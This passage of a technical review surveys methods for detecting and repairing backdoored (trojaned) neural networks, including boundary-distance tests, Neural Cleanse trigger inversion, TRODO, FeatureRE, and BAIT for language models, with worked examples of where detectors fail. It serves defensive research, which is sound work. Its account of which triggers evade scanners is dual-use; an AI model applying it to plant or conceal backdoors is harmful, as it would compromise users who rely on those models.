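To measure this, they took the change that DeepFool found for each image, scaled it to length 1 and made it a column of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix show how the columns are spread over perpendicular directions. If there are just two columns, at right angles to each other, the two singular values are equal. At 60 degrees, the smaller value is 58% of the larger, and at 10 degrees it is 9%. So if the largest singular value is much larger than the rest, the changes mostly point the same way.

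On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the singular values fell faster in trojaned models than in clean ones for both many-to-one and many-to-many mappings, though the differences were not large. Compared with clean models, the first 100 singular values accounted for 3% more of the total in many-to-many models and 2% less in many-to-one models. The lower share in many-to-one models is compatible with one stronger shared direction if the remaining directions are more scattered. Edraki and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a slightly more curved boundary.

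Their detector turns the shared direction into a test:

1. Take a batch of clean images, 40 per class in most of the experiments, and estimate for each one the shortest step to the boundary.
2. Scale every step to length 1, add them up and rescale the sum to a fixed length. Steps that agree reinforce each other, whereas steps in unrelated directions largely cancel out.
3. Add the result to every image in the batch and repeat, for up to ten rounds or until more than half of the batch gets a wrong label.
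4. Add the final perturbation to the remaining clean images. If at least half of them get a wrong label, report the model as trojaned.

The fixed perturbation length on CIFAR-10 was 10, about eleven times the average boundary distance in clean models. A shorter perturbation in some direction can move almost any image across the boundary, so the test depends on whether perturbations in a single direction move most images across.

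The detector classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly, compared with 92.5% for the best of four other detectors and 66.8% for Neural Cleanse. It also caught 99.4% of the many-to-many models, whose boundary distances were longer than normal. It did less well on other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST it raised no false alarms but missed a quarter of the many-to-many models, and on MNIST it wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean models. Its accuracy on TrojAI's Rounds 0, 1 and 2 was 85%, 83% and 73%.

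Adversarially trained models were the hardest. On Round 3 of TrojAI, which consists of such models, accuracy was 61%, not far above guessing. Edraki and colleagues had only five images per class for this round, which they consider too few to find the right direction. They also suspect that adversarial training changes the boundary in ways that hide the signal. This is plausible, since Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training changed the boundary more than anything else they varied.

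### Mapping the labels around clean images

DeepFool needs the model's gradients. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper from *BURN*, uses only predicted labels. Any three images define a flat plane, even in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and every point on that plane is also an image. The method picks three clean images at random, extends the plane well beyond them and has the model label a grid of 100 by 100 points. It then colours each point by its label to make a two-dimensional map. It does this for 20 sets of three images, so it needs 60 clean images in all.

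The areas with the labels of the three clean images were smaller in the maps of trojaned models than in those of clean models, and the target label covered much of the space around them, sometimes 80% to 90% of the map. Su and colleagues attribute both changes to a shortcut from the other classes to the target label.

These maps extend much farther than a search for the nearest boundary. Su and colleagues lengthen each axis by a factor of five in both directions, so the three images take up only a small part of the map. Most of the other points are extrapolations with pixel values far outside the normal range, unless the program clips them. A large target area therefore mainly shows which label the network assigns to strange, high-contrast inputs, and it could appear even if the model's nearest boundary hasn't moved.

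The method computes two scores from each map and averages them over the 20 maps. One is the share of the map with the labels of the three clean images. The other is the Rényi entropy,

$$H = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\left(\sum_m p_m^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

where $p_m$ is the share of the map that has label $m$. If ten labels have equal shares, $H$ is 2.30. If one label has 80% of the map and the others divide the rest, $H$ is 0.25. The high value of $\alpha$ makes the largest area count for nearly everything. The cutoff that Su and colleagues suggest for CIFAR-10 is 0.873, which corresponds to a largest label with roughly 46% of the map. Low values of either score suggest a backdoor.

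The experiments covered seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and network, with 20 clean models and 20 trojaned models per attack in each. The table gives the AUC averaged over the attacks, with the AUC for the worst attack in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Entropy | Area of clean labels | Neural Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 89% (74%) | 89% (75%) | 77% (54%) |
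| GTSRB, MobileNet-V3 | 99% (94%) | 98% (90%) | 89% (66%) |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 91% (75%) | 98% (90%) | 87% (70%) |
| ImageNet-10, ViT-B-16 | 88% (73%) | 94% (88%) | 87% (68%) |

Both scores did better than Neural Cleanse on average, and a scan of a CIFAR-10 model took about 37 seconds instead of four minutes. But 20 maps of 10,000 points require 200,000 predictions, which is no problem with a local copy of the model but could be slow and expensive through a paid online service.

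The label mapping made a large difference, as it did for boundary distance. Both scores separated the models perfectly when a patch trigger sent all ten CIFAR-10 classes to one label. When each class had its own target, the AUC fell to 75% for the area score and to 42%, worse than guessing, for the entropy score. With ten targets, no single label can surround the clean images, although the images' own areas may still shrink.

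Two triggers were exceptions even with a single target. The entropy score missed the Blended overlay, and Su and colleagues suggest that this trigger may not create a shortcut from clean images. With WaNet, clean labels covered more of the map than in clean models, the reverse of the usual change. They think WaNet may make the network more robust on clean images. This fits Nguyen and Tran's training method, which included images with randomly altered warps and correct labels. Such images work much like ordinary data augmentation. A user who flags only models with small clean areas would rate a WaNet model as especially safe.

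Detection was also worse when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data instead of the usual 10%, and some of the attacks worked less well at that rate. On ready-made models from a public benchmark, fixed cutoffs gave accuracies of 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-100. Those percentages would fit test sets of 8 or 16 models, which would be too few to estimate reliably how often a fixed cutoff fails.

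### Starting from images outside the classes

A clean photograph of a ship contains strong evidence for one label, and adversarial training can push the decision boundary far from it. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as a fish for a CIFAR-10 model. A well-behaved classifier should have little confidence in any label for such an image. With ten classes, its highest probability might be close to 10%.

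The TRODO method looks for "blind spots", regions where a trojaned model is confident about an image that resembles none of its training classes. The first test of the idea added known triggers to images of pure noise. This raised the confidence of trojaned models much more than that of clean ones. Because the trigger works whatever else is in the picture, a trojaned model can be confident even when the picture contains no object.

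A scanner doesn't know the trigger, so TRODO searches for a small change that has a similar effect. It uses projected gradient descent to raise the model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to. If $c_f(x)$ is this highest probability and $\delta_i$ the change found for image $x_i$, the score is the average rise over $N$ images:

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c_f(x_i+\delta_i)-c_f(x_i)\right], \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

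Suppose the confidence starts at 0.10 in both models and rises to 0.50 in the clean model and 0.85 in the trojaned one. The scores are then 0.40 and 0.75. A clean photograph would be much less useful, because confidence that starts at 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01.

The starting images work best if they look somewhat like the training data. If a user has some clean images, TRODO makes suitable starting images by distorting each one with three harsh transformations in random order. A user without clean images can distort pictures from another collection, such as Tiny ImageNet. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the length of change that raises the average confidence of a separate model, known to be clean, to 0.5.

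Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO against eight attacks on five image datasets. They used 160 clean and 160 trojaned models for each dataset and label mapping. With clean images available, TRODO's average accuracy was 91% for backdoors with one target and 88% for backdoors in which every class has its own target. Without clean images, it was 79% for both.

On adversarially trained models, the averages with clean images were only slightly lower, at 87% and 86%. MM-BD, a scanner that looks for an unusually large score margin for one label, fell from 79% to 62% on backdoors with one target. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that adversarial training protects a network against changes to images of its own classes but leaves it vulnerable to changes to other images. Perturbations can therefore still reach the blind spots. On TrojAI's Round 3, TRODO scored 77%, compared with 61% for Edraki and colleagues'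 detector. Another scanner, K-Arm, scored 79% there and also beat TRODO on Rounds 0 and 1.

TRODO's comparison with other scanners is flawed in the tests with many targets. Half the models in those tests are clean, so a scanner that called every model clean would be right half the time. Yet Mirzaei and colleagues report an average accuracy of 23% for Neural Cleanse, so either it did far worse than chance or they calculated the figure in some other way. TRODO's own figures are more informative than its lead over such scanners.

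TRODO is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86% with the target confidence at 0.4, 91% at 0.5, 81% at 0.6 and 88% at 0.7. With 320 models, chance would rarely produce differences that large. Accuracy also depends on the starting images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 97% with photographs from STL-10, another set of everyday objects and animals, but 79% with pictures of clothing. The cutoff is based on how scores vary between images in one clean model, but a user needs to know how they vary between clean models. When an attacker trained the model specifically to defeat the score, average accuracy fell to 74% in the worst case.

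### Why clean accuracy survives

The decision boundary can move a long way between and around clean images without changing clean accuracy, which depends only on the labels the network gives those images. Even without a backdoor, a network can be accurate when the boundary is close to most images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 95% of test images correctly, although nearly all of them lie within 0.25 of a boundary.

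Mirzaei and colleagues compare a backdoor to benign overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training data and still does well on new data. They support this with a theorem about least-squares fitting that covers a linear model and a simplified two-layer network that is linear in its parameters. The training set has $n$ clean examples, whose target values are an exact linear function of the input, and $m$ poisoned ones, which are clean inputs plus the same trigger $t$ and all have the same target value. They prove that, in the limit of large $n$, the model's sensitivity to small worst-case changes grows at least in proportion to $(m/n)\,\|t\|$.

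The theorem concerns sensitivity and leaves out clean accuracy, but one can solve the linear case directly and look at both. Suppose that clean inputs average zero and that the trigger has length $\tau$ and points in a direction the ordinary task doesn't use. Let $v$ be the variance of clean inputs in that direction, and assume it is uncorrelated with the other directions. If $\rho = m/n$ and the poisoned examples have target value $y_c$, least squares gives the trigger's direction the weight

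$$a = \frac{\rho\,\tau\,y_c}{(1+\rho)\,v+\rho\,\tau^2}$$

The variance $v$ appears in the denominator because any weight $a$ on the trigger direction changes the scores of clean inputs, typically by $a\sqrt{v}$. If clean inputs hardly vary along this direction, the weight barely affects their scores.

The table shows three cases with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, $\tau = 1$ and $y_c = 3$. The inputs follow a normal distribution, a positive score means the target label, and the ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for an input at distance 1 from the clean model's boundary.

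| Spread of clean inputs along the trigger ($\sqrt{v}$) | Weight a | Attack success rate | Clean labels that change | Boundary distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 23% | 8.5% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.70 | 99.6% | 9.2% | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.29 |

When clean inputs barely vary along the trigger, the attack almost always works, and the model's label changes for only one clean input in a hundred, even though the boundary moves to less than a third of its original distance from clean inputs. The attack mostly fails, and still damages the model, if clean inputs vary as much along the trigger as in other directions.

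Many triggers change an image mostly in directions where clean images vary little. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so clean images differ a lot in brightness and smooth shading but little in fine, irregular patterns such as a block of random pixels. The white square on Flower102 overlaps more with the variation in clean images, because real white flowers vary in a similar direction, and that trigger worked on only 90% of inputs.

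The formula also limits the theorem, since the weight grows in proportion to the poisoned share and the trigger's length only while $\rho\tau^2$ is small compared with $v$. As the trigger gets longer beyond that point, the weight levels off and then falls, because a long trigger needs only a small weight to produce the target value. So in this linear setting, sensitivity cannot keep growing with the trigger's length.

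A linear model has only one boundary, which a backdoor always brings closer to clean inputs. Such a model can't reproduce a many-to-many backdoor, in which the same trigger pushes different objects towards different labels, so it can't explain the longer distances that Edraki and colleagues found. It also exaggerates the effect of a many-to-one backdoor, which shortened the average distance on CIFAR-10 by only 3%. In a deep network, each image already has boundary crossings very close to it in dozens of directions, and the crossing that the trigger creates is usually farther away. The nearest crossing therefore stays about where it was, and the backdoor is easier to find by looking for a direction that many images share or a label that is unusually easy to reach.

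## Can the smallest label-flipping pattern reveal a trojaned model?

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for the smallest pattern that sends clean images to each label, then checks whether the pattern for any label is unusually small. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion, and most later versions build on Neural Cleanse.

### The search and the outlier test

Let $s_i$ be the size of the smallest pattern that sends images of all other classes to label $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for label $t$. Neural Cleanse relies on

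$$s_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} s_i$$

The left half must be true if the trigger works, because the trigger is one of the patterns that send images to $t$. The right half is an assumption. It is plausible for a nine-pixel patch, since getting every kind of image labelled "frog" without a backdoor should take many more pixels, but it fails for a trigger that covers the whole image. Even then $s_t$ may be small, because the smallest working pattern can be much smaller than the trigger.

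The search describes a pattern by its colours $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is the model's loss on the label $t$, which is low when the altered images get that label. The second adds up the mask values, so it favours small patterns. Gradient descent adjusts $m$ and $p$ together, while the program changes $\lambda$ as it goes so that the pattern shrinks but still works on most of the images.

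Suppose that the search on a ten-class model ends with these mask sizes:

15, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84, 88, 92, 97, 105

The median mask size is 82. The distances from it are 67, 20, 12, 7, 2, 2, 6, 10, 15 and 23, and their median, the median absolute deviation, is 11. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution and gives 16.3. The smallest mask is 67 below the median, so its anomaly index is 67/16.3 = 4.1. The usual cutoff is 2, so Neural Cleanse would report this label as the target of a backdoor.

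With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same label would score only about 2.5, because the outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. With ten labels, that score can never exceed 2.85, however small the pattern is. Medians avoid this as long as most labels are normal. If the backdoor had five target labels with pattern sizes of 15, 17, 18, 20 and 22, and the other five labels had sizes of 84, 88, 92, 97 and 105, the median would be 53 and the label with the smallest pattern would score 0.7.

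The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of classes. If mask sizes in clean models varied independently and followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of labels would score above 2 on the small side by chance. At least one label would do so in about 21% of clean models with ten classes and 63% of those with 43 classes, the number in GTSRB. Real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution, but a cutoff of 2 can't have the same false-alarm rate for every number of classes.

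### Searching for fewer pixels

The measured size of a pattern depends on how well the search works, and Neural Cleanse's search often stops early. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find a pattern that makes a clean CIFAR-10 model classify planes as dogs. The pattern changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of planes. Most of its mask values were below 0.1, but once fewer than about 150 pixels were left, removing more of those with low mask values quickly made the pattern fail.

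Two features of the objective help explain this. First, the penalty is the same for ten pixels at full strength as for a hundred at a tenth of full strength, so it doesn't favour compact patterns over faint, spread-out ones. Second, the mask and colour are multiplied together, so a small change in $p$ alters the pixel in proportion to $m$, and a small change in $m$ alters it in proportion to $p - x$. The search therefore gets little guidance on the colour where the mask is close to zero, and little guidance on the mask where the colour is close to that of the image. Tao and colleagues plotted the loss around a solution and found several dips in which a search could get stuck.

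Their method drops the mask. It gives each pixel value two variables, $b^+$ for brightening and $b^-$ for darkening:

$$x' = \text{clip}\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b^+ + 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b^- + 1)\right)$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "clip" keeps the result in that range. Because $\tanh$ levels off at $-1$ and $1$, each of the two terms tends to settle near 0 (no change) or 1 (the largest possible change). At $b^+ = -3$, for example, the pixel is only 0.0025 brighter, and a step of 0.1 in $b^+$ changes it by about 0.0005. With a single $\tanh$ for both directions, "no change" would lie at the steepest point of the curve, where the same step would change the pixel by 0.1, so changes to unneeded pixels would rarely settle at zero.

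For the planes, this search found a 39-pixel pattern that worked 83% of the time. Tao and colleagues also compared the two methods on eight pairs of ImageNet classes, again in a clean model. Neural Cleanse's patterns averaged about 26,500 pixels, more than half of the image, and worked on 42% of new images. The new method's patterns averaged about 580 pixels and worked on 62%. Each took under five minutes to find, compared with about nine for Neural Cleanse.

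The gain in detection was much smaller. K-Arm, a scanner based on Neural Cleanse's search, was already close to 90% accurate on 300 TrojAI models, and the new search raised this by two percentage points. This is less surprising given that the outlier test depends on the gap in pattern size between labels. A better search also finds smaller patterns for the clean labels, so it helps only where it shrinks the target label's pattern more than theirs.

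The new search detected models trojaned with WaNet that Neural Cleanse missed. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the cutoff, while the new search gave 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and between 2.59 and 3.15 on three other datasets. WaNet's trigger warps the whole image, but Tao and colleagues found that the models had also learned simple features such as curly lines. A small pattern with those features is an alternative trigger, which activates the backdoor without resembling the trained trigger. The comparison gives only one index per dataset, so we can't tell from it how often the new search would raise a false alarm on clean models.

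The result can also depend on how long the search runs. K-Arm divides search time between labels, favouring those whose patterns are small or shrinking fast. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching every label in full. In one TrojAI model, the target label's pattern stayed larger than many others until the fifth round and only later stood out as unusually small, so a scan that stopped earlier would have missed it.

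### Triggers with no compact pattern

Some triggers have no single pattern to find. The input-aware attack uses a different pattern for each image, and a colour filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore look for the trigger inside the network. They base their scanner, FeatureRE, on the assumption that certain neurons take nearly the same values on every triggered image, whatever else the image contains.

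For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, an image of a cat produces the values (2, 0, 1) and an image of a truck produces (0, 3, 0.5). If the trigger sets the third neuron to 6, the triggered images produce (2, 0, 6) and (0, 3, 6). The activations of all triggered images then lie on the plane where the third value is 6, even if the changes to their pixels have nothing in common.

Wang and colleagues support this assumption with plots of six attacks on CIFAR-10, in which triggered images lie close to a plane and clean ones do not. The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the height of each point is only the overall length of the activations in the neurons most relevant to the trigger, and quite different activations can have the same length.

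FeatureRE splits the network after its last convolutional layer and then, for each pair of a source label and a target label, alternates between two searches:

1. It trains a small image-to-image network to act as the trigger. The altered images must stay similar to the originals and must produce nearly the same values in a chosen set of neurons.
2. It adjusts that set of neurons, which may cover at most about 5% of the layer, so that writing the average of those values into a clean image's features produces the target label.

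FeatureRE reports a backdoor if overwriting the neurons works on more than 80% of the clean images from the source label. The table gives the share of models each scanner classified correctly, out of 20 clean and 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 models per attack. TABOR and ABS are two more scanners that build on Neural Cleanse.

| Attack | TABOR | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 93% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
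| Colour filter | 55% | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet | 50% | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 50% | 58% | 55% | 95% |

The older scanners were about as good on the patch attack, but on the other attacks TABOR and K-Arm often did little better than guessing. FeatureRE also did well when each class had its own target, detecting nine of ten trojaned models with one false alarm on ten clean ones. Neural Cleanse's test works poorly in this case because no label stands out, but FeatureRE checks each pair of labels against a fixed standard.

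A fixed standard needs suitable limits, because overwriting enough neurons would change the label of almost any image, even in a clean model. When Wang and colleagues let the altered images differ more from the originals, FeatureRE detected all 20 models trojaned with the input-aware backdoor, up from 19, but it also wrongly flagged three of 20 clean models, up from one. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above for all the limits they tried. It fell noticeably when they used fewer than ten clean images per class.

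### Searching for words

Gradient search needs to make small changes, but the words in a prompt can't be changed gradually. DBS, a scanner that Reese and colleagues describe, therefore gives each word position in the trigger a weight for every token in the vocabulary, with the weights at each position adding up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' numerical representations, so the search can adjust the weights in small steps.

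The search must end on a real token, with nearly all the weight on one entry. DBS controls this with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become weights. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1. Starting with a low temperature makes the loss so rugged that the search gets stuck, so DBS lowers the temperature in stages. On classifiers built on language models, DBS was up to 23 percentage points more accurate than ASCC, one of four methods in the comparison.

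Another scanner, BAIT, tests models that write text by looking for the response the attacker planted instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model answer with a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence when its first word is added to an ordinary prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with the same high-probability text across many prompts. In tests on 125 models, about half of them trojaned, its average AUC was 98%, compared with 61% for methods that searched for the trigger and the response together.

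The planted responses in these tests were fixed texts, mostly 5 to 20 words long. A backdoor that makes a model condescending, for example, has no fixed sentence to recover. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved problem despite BAIT's scores, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

### Why tolerant triggers are easier to find

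A gradient search moves downhill from its starting point, so it finds a low point only if its path leads into the surrounding basin. Suppose the possible patterns lie on a line of length 10 and the working trigger sits in a basin of width 1. A random start lands in the basin 10% of the time, and at least one of ten starts does so 65% of the time. If the basin is only 0.1 wide, these figures fall to 1% and 10%. A narrow basin also requires small steps, because a step longer than the basin's width can jump over it.

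Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version for piecewise linear functions of one variable, the kind that ReLU networks produce along a line. A search from a random start is more likely to reach the best point when the basin around that point is larger. This probability includes searches that start outside the basin and jump into it on a later step. They argue that triggers that tolerate larger changes have wider basins, which would explain why Neural Cleanse tended to do better against such triggers in their comparison of ten attacks.

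The argument doesn't carry over directly to thousands of pixels. Even a three-by-three colour patch has 27 values. If the basin covered half of the range for each value, it would contain $0.5^{27}$ of all possible patches, or less than one in 100 million. Almost no random start would land in the basin, yet trigger searches do find small patches. The slopes outside the basin must therefore lead the search towards it, and the one-dimensional theorem can't describe those slopes in a real network.

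Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in many dimensions, the search converges faster if the function changes slowly near its lowest point. The proof assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope can be zero only at a global minimum, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The theorem therefore doesn't cover functions with poor local minima, which are often the difficulty in practice. Tao and colleagues found several in the loss that Neural Cleanse minimises.

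Trigger tolerance is also an imperfect measure of the basin's size, because a basin can be narrow in the most damaging direction and wide in many others. The search can also succeed without finding the attacker's trigger, since a backdoor with an exact trained trigger could still have a broad alternative, as the WaNet models had with their curly lines. The basin argument is a reasonable explanation of the correlation, but one can't use it to predict whether a scan of a particular model will succeed.

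### TrojAI's verdict on inversion and weight analysis

The main alternative to trigger inversion in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the network's parameters and needs no inputs. One version adds up the final-layer weights for each label. A trojaned model must assign the target label to almost any image that carries the trigger, so that label's weights tend to have an unusually large sum, which a simple outlier test can detect. Other versions train a classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or trojaned.

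Once such a classifier is built, it can check a model with a single quick calculation, whereas inversion requires a long search for every model. But the classifier needs a large and varied collection of training models, and it outputs only a probability. Inversion can produce a pattern that the user can add to an image to see whether the label changes. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets available and got much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant. Inversion's advantage grew in the later phases as the models got larger. Zhu and colleagues count nine of eleven TrojAI rounds as wins for inversion and the other two for weight analysis.

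Reese and colleagues list results for inversion methods in 17 rounds. The best team's AUC was at least 90% in all but two, a 2022 round of image classifiers (86%) and a round on network traffic (71%). Results also varied a lot between teams on the same models. In the image round of February 2021, the three teams scored 93%, 90% and 61%, so the details of the search matter as much as the general approach.

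Some of the best scores in that list don't come from finding a trigger. The method with near-perfect results in the two reinforcement-learning rounds measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to each part of its observations, then passes these measurements to a classifier trained on known agents. According to its description, it doesn't perform explicit trigger inversion. In the language-model round, one of the two perfect scores came from measuring how strongly the model had memorised certain sequences, and the other came from BAIT. The list is therefore stronger evidence for inversion on image models and text classifiers than on other kinds of model.

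Even on images, some teams moved away from a simple size test. A scanner called TopoTrigger recovers several candidate triggers and describes each by its shape, colour and success at flipping labels. A trained classifier is then used to label the model as clean or trojaned based on these features. The scanner's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Such scanners therefore need a collection of models already known to be clean or trojaned, as weight analysis does. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check and inversion to confirm a suspicion.

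### What makes a backdoor detectable?

A team at Indiana University, whose analysis Reese and colleagues include, studies detectability by comparing two tasks. One is the ordinary task, described by how often each combination of image and label occurs. The other is the task the trojaned model has in effect learned, in which triggered images with the target label are much more common. The task distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of labelled images under the two tasks.

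Let $P$ be the probability that an ordinary input is one on which the trigger would work. Let $\beta$ be the probability weight that the learned task gives to triggered inputs, relative to the weight of the clean inputs they come from. For a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data, the team's upper and lower bounds coincide and give

$$d = \frac{\beta P}{1+\beta P}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and ten equally common classes, a trigger that works on nine classes gives a $P$ of 0.9 and a distance of 0.083. A trigger that works on only one class gives a $P$ of 0.1 and a distance of 0.010, which is about eight times closer to the ordinary task. If the trigger occurs in ordinary data, the distance also depends on how often it occurs and how much the attacker's labels differ from the usual ones.

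In a real model, variations of the trigger also work, so the team argues that a trigger that tolerates more variation increases $P$. A backdoor can also change the labels of some clean inputs by accident, which increases $\beta$. On this account, backdoors are easiest to detect when they work on many classes, tolerate many variations of the trigger and change the labels of some clean inputs.

These conclusions agree with the basin argument, but the two are not independent, since several of the same researchers worked on both. A scanner can't measure $d$ directly, because that would require knowing both tasks. $d$ is also a difference between probabilities, not a distance in pixels. A large white square and a single bright pixel can have the same $\beta$ and $P$, and therefore the same $d$, but Neural Cleanse would find very different mask sizes for them.

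### Small patterns in clean models

Tao and colleagues found all their ImageNet patterns in a model that nobody had tampered with. One pattern changed 822 pixels, less than 2% of the image, and made the model classify 70% of loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos. Tao and colleagues attribute such natural backdoors, or natural trojans, to uneven training data.

These patterns convert one class into another, which is usually easier than converting all classes at once. A scanner that also looks for source-specific backdoors will find many natural patterns, because it must search each pair of labels separately. In object detectors, according to Reese and colleagues, natural patches can work more than 50% of the time, while a search for a planted trigger often recovers a version that works only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone therefore can't distinguish a natural patch from a planted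 trigger.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested how far the two overlap in TrojAI's Round 11, which used traffic-sign classifiers. In both clean and trojaned models, they searched for patches of different sizes that would change a sign's label. Large patches worked well on both. When the patches were small and placed on the sign itself, as many planted triggers are, only some trojaned models had patches with very high success rates.

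Many of those patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models, 73% produced the trigger's target label when the trigger was meant for their starting class, compared with 18% when it was not. When the rediscovered triggers were excluded, clean and trojaned models had similar results. The patches also needed optimised contents, since noise patches and unfamiliar signs of the same small size hardly ever worked, though a plain black patch on the sign sometimes did. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers and did not appear to distort the programme's results.

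Round 11 was a poor place to look for such a distortion. Only one of its 108 clean models was misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors, so there were hardly any false alarms for natural patterns to explain. In nine other rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were misclassified this widely. These models often had stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. In Round 5, which tested text classifiers, half of them came from one of the eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Nobody has shown that these models contain natural trojans, and the detectors may have been trained on fewer models of that kind.

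Ex-Ray, an addition to other scanners, uses neuron values to try to recognise natural patterns. It first finds the neurons that distinguish two classes, so that swapping their values between the classes makes the model label each as the other. If the suspected trigger acts mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural difference between the classes. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%. However, it could dismiss a planted trigger built from ordinary features of the target class.

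Natural patterns can cause both false positives and false negatives in the outlier test. In the ten-label example, suppose the model is clean and the smallest mask has size 40 instead of 15, because one class has a distinctive feature. That label scores 2.6, and Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor. Now suppose the model has a backdoor with a mask of size 15, but several other labels have small natural patterns, so the sizes are 15, 25, 35, 48, 60, 72, 84, 92, 97 and 105. The median is 66, the scaled deviation is 42, and the backdoored label scores only 1.2, so Neural Cleanse misses it.

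Neural Cleanse compares each label with the model's other labels, which works only if all labels are about equally hard to reach without a backdoor. Comparing each label with the same label in several clean models avoids this assumption. If the mask for "stop sign" has size 40 in the suspect model and between 35 and 45 in clean ones, it is normal, even if it is much smaller than the suspect model's other masks. A mask of size 50 for another label would be suspicious if that label's mask were always about 80 in clean models.

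As with boundary distances, the clean models must match the suspect model in data and training. The defender must also run the same search for the same length of time on every model, since a better or longer search finds smaller patterns in all of them. Someone who has downloaded a single model and knows little about its training may find it harder to obtain matching clean models than to obtain the scanner.

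## Can boundary measurements guide the repair of a trojaned model?

A backdoor shifts the decision boundary so that the target label is easier to reach from images of other classes, and repairing the model means moving that part of the boundary back. In the linear example with the score $x_1 + a x_2$, the repair has to lower $a$, the weight on the trigger. Fine-tuning on triggered inputs with their correct labels does this, because the loss on such an input, $\ln(1+e^{a-2})$, falls as $a$ falls. Fine-tuning on clean inputs doesn't lower $a$, because $x_2$ is 0 in those inputs and so their loss doesn't depend on $a$.

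The trigger stops working on this input once $a$ is below 2, but by then the boundary may have moved only part of the way back. If fine-tuning lowers $a$ from 5 to 1.5, the boundary distance of the clean input rises from 0.39 to 1.11, compared with 1.99 in the clean model, where $a$ was 0.1. The activation threshold is then 1.33, so a trigger a third stronger than the original would work. A tester who measured only the attack success rate (ASR) of the original trigger would consider this model fully repaired.

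### Unlearning a recovered trigger

BURN fine-tunes on the poisoned training images, but a user with only a trained model and some clean images has to recover a trigger first, for example with Neural Cleanse. The user can then add the trigger to clean images and fine-tune the model on these images with their correct labels.

This approach can fail because the recovered pattern may be only part of the trigger. Suppose the trigger sets two numbers, $x_2$ and $x_3$, to 1, and the score is $x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3$. With $x_1 = -2$, setting $x_2$ alone to 1 already gives a score of 1, so a search for the smallest pattern will stop there. If unlearning then lowers the weight on $x_2$ to 1, the recovered pattern fails, with a score of $-1$, but the full trigger still works, with a score of $-2 + 1 + 3 = 2$.

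### Unlearning the worst shared perturbation

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine recovery and unlearning in one objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner part looks for the one perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to all $n$ clean images. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the perturbed images get their correct labels $y_i$. Adversarial training has the same form but gives each image its own perturbation, whereas here all images share one, as they would share a trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the target label, and the objective assumes only that the trigger is no longer than $C$. Zeng and colleagues set $C$ to 10 in the L2 norm. A white three-by-three patch on a black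 corner of a colour image has a length of 5.2, well within the limit.

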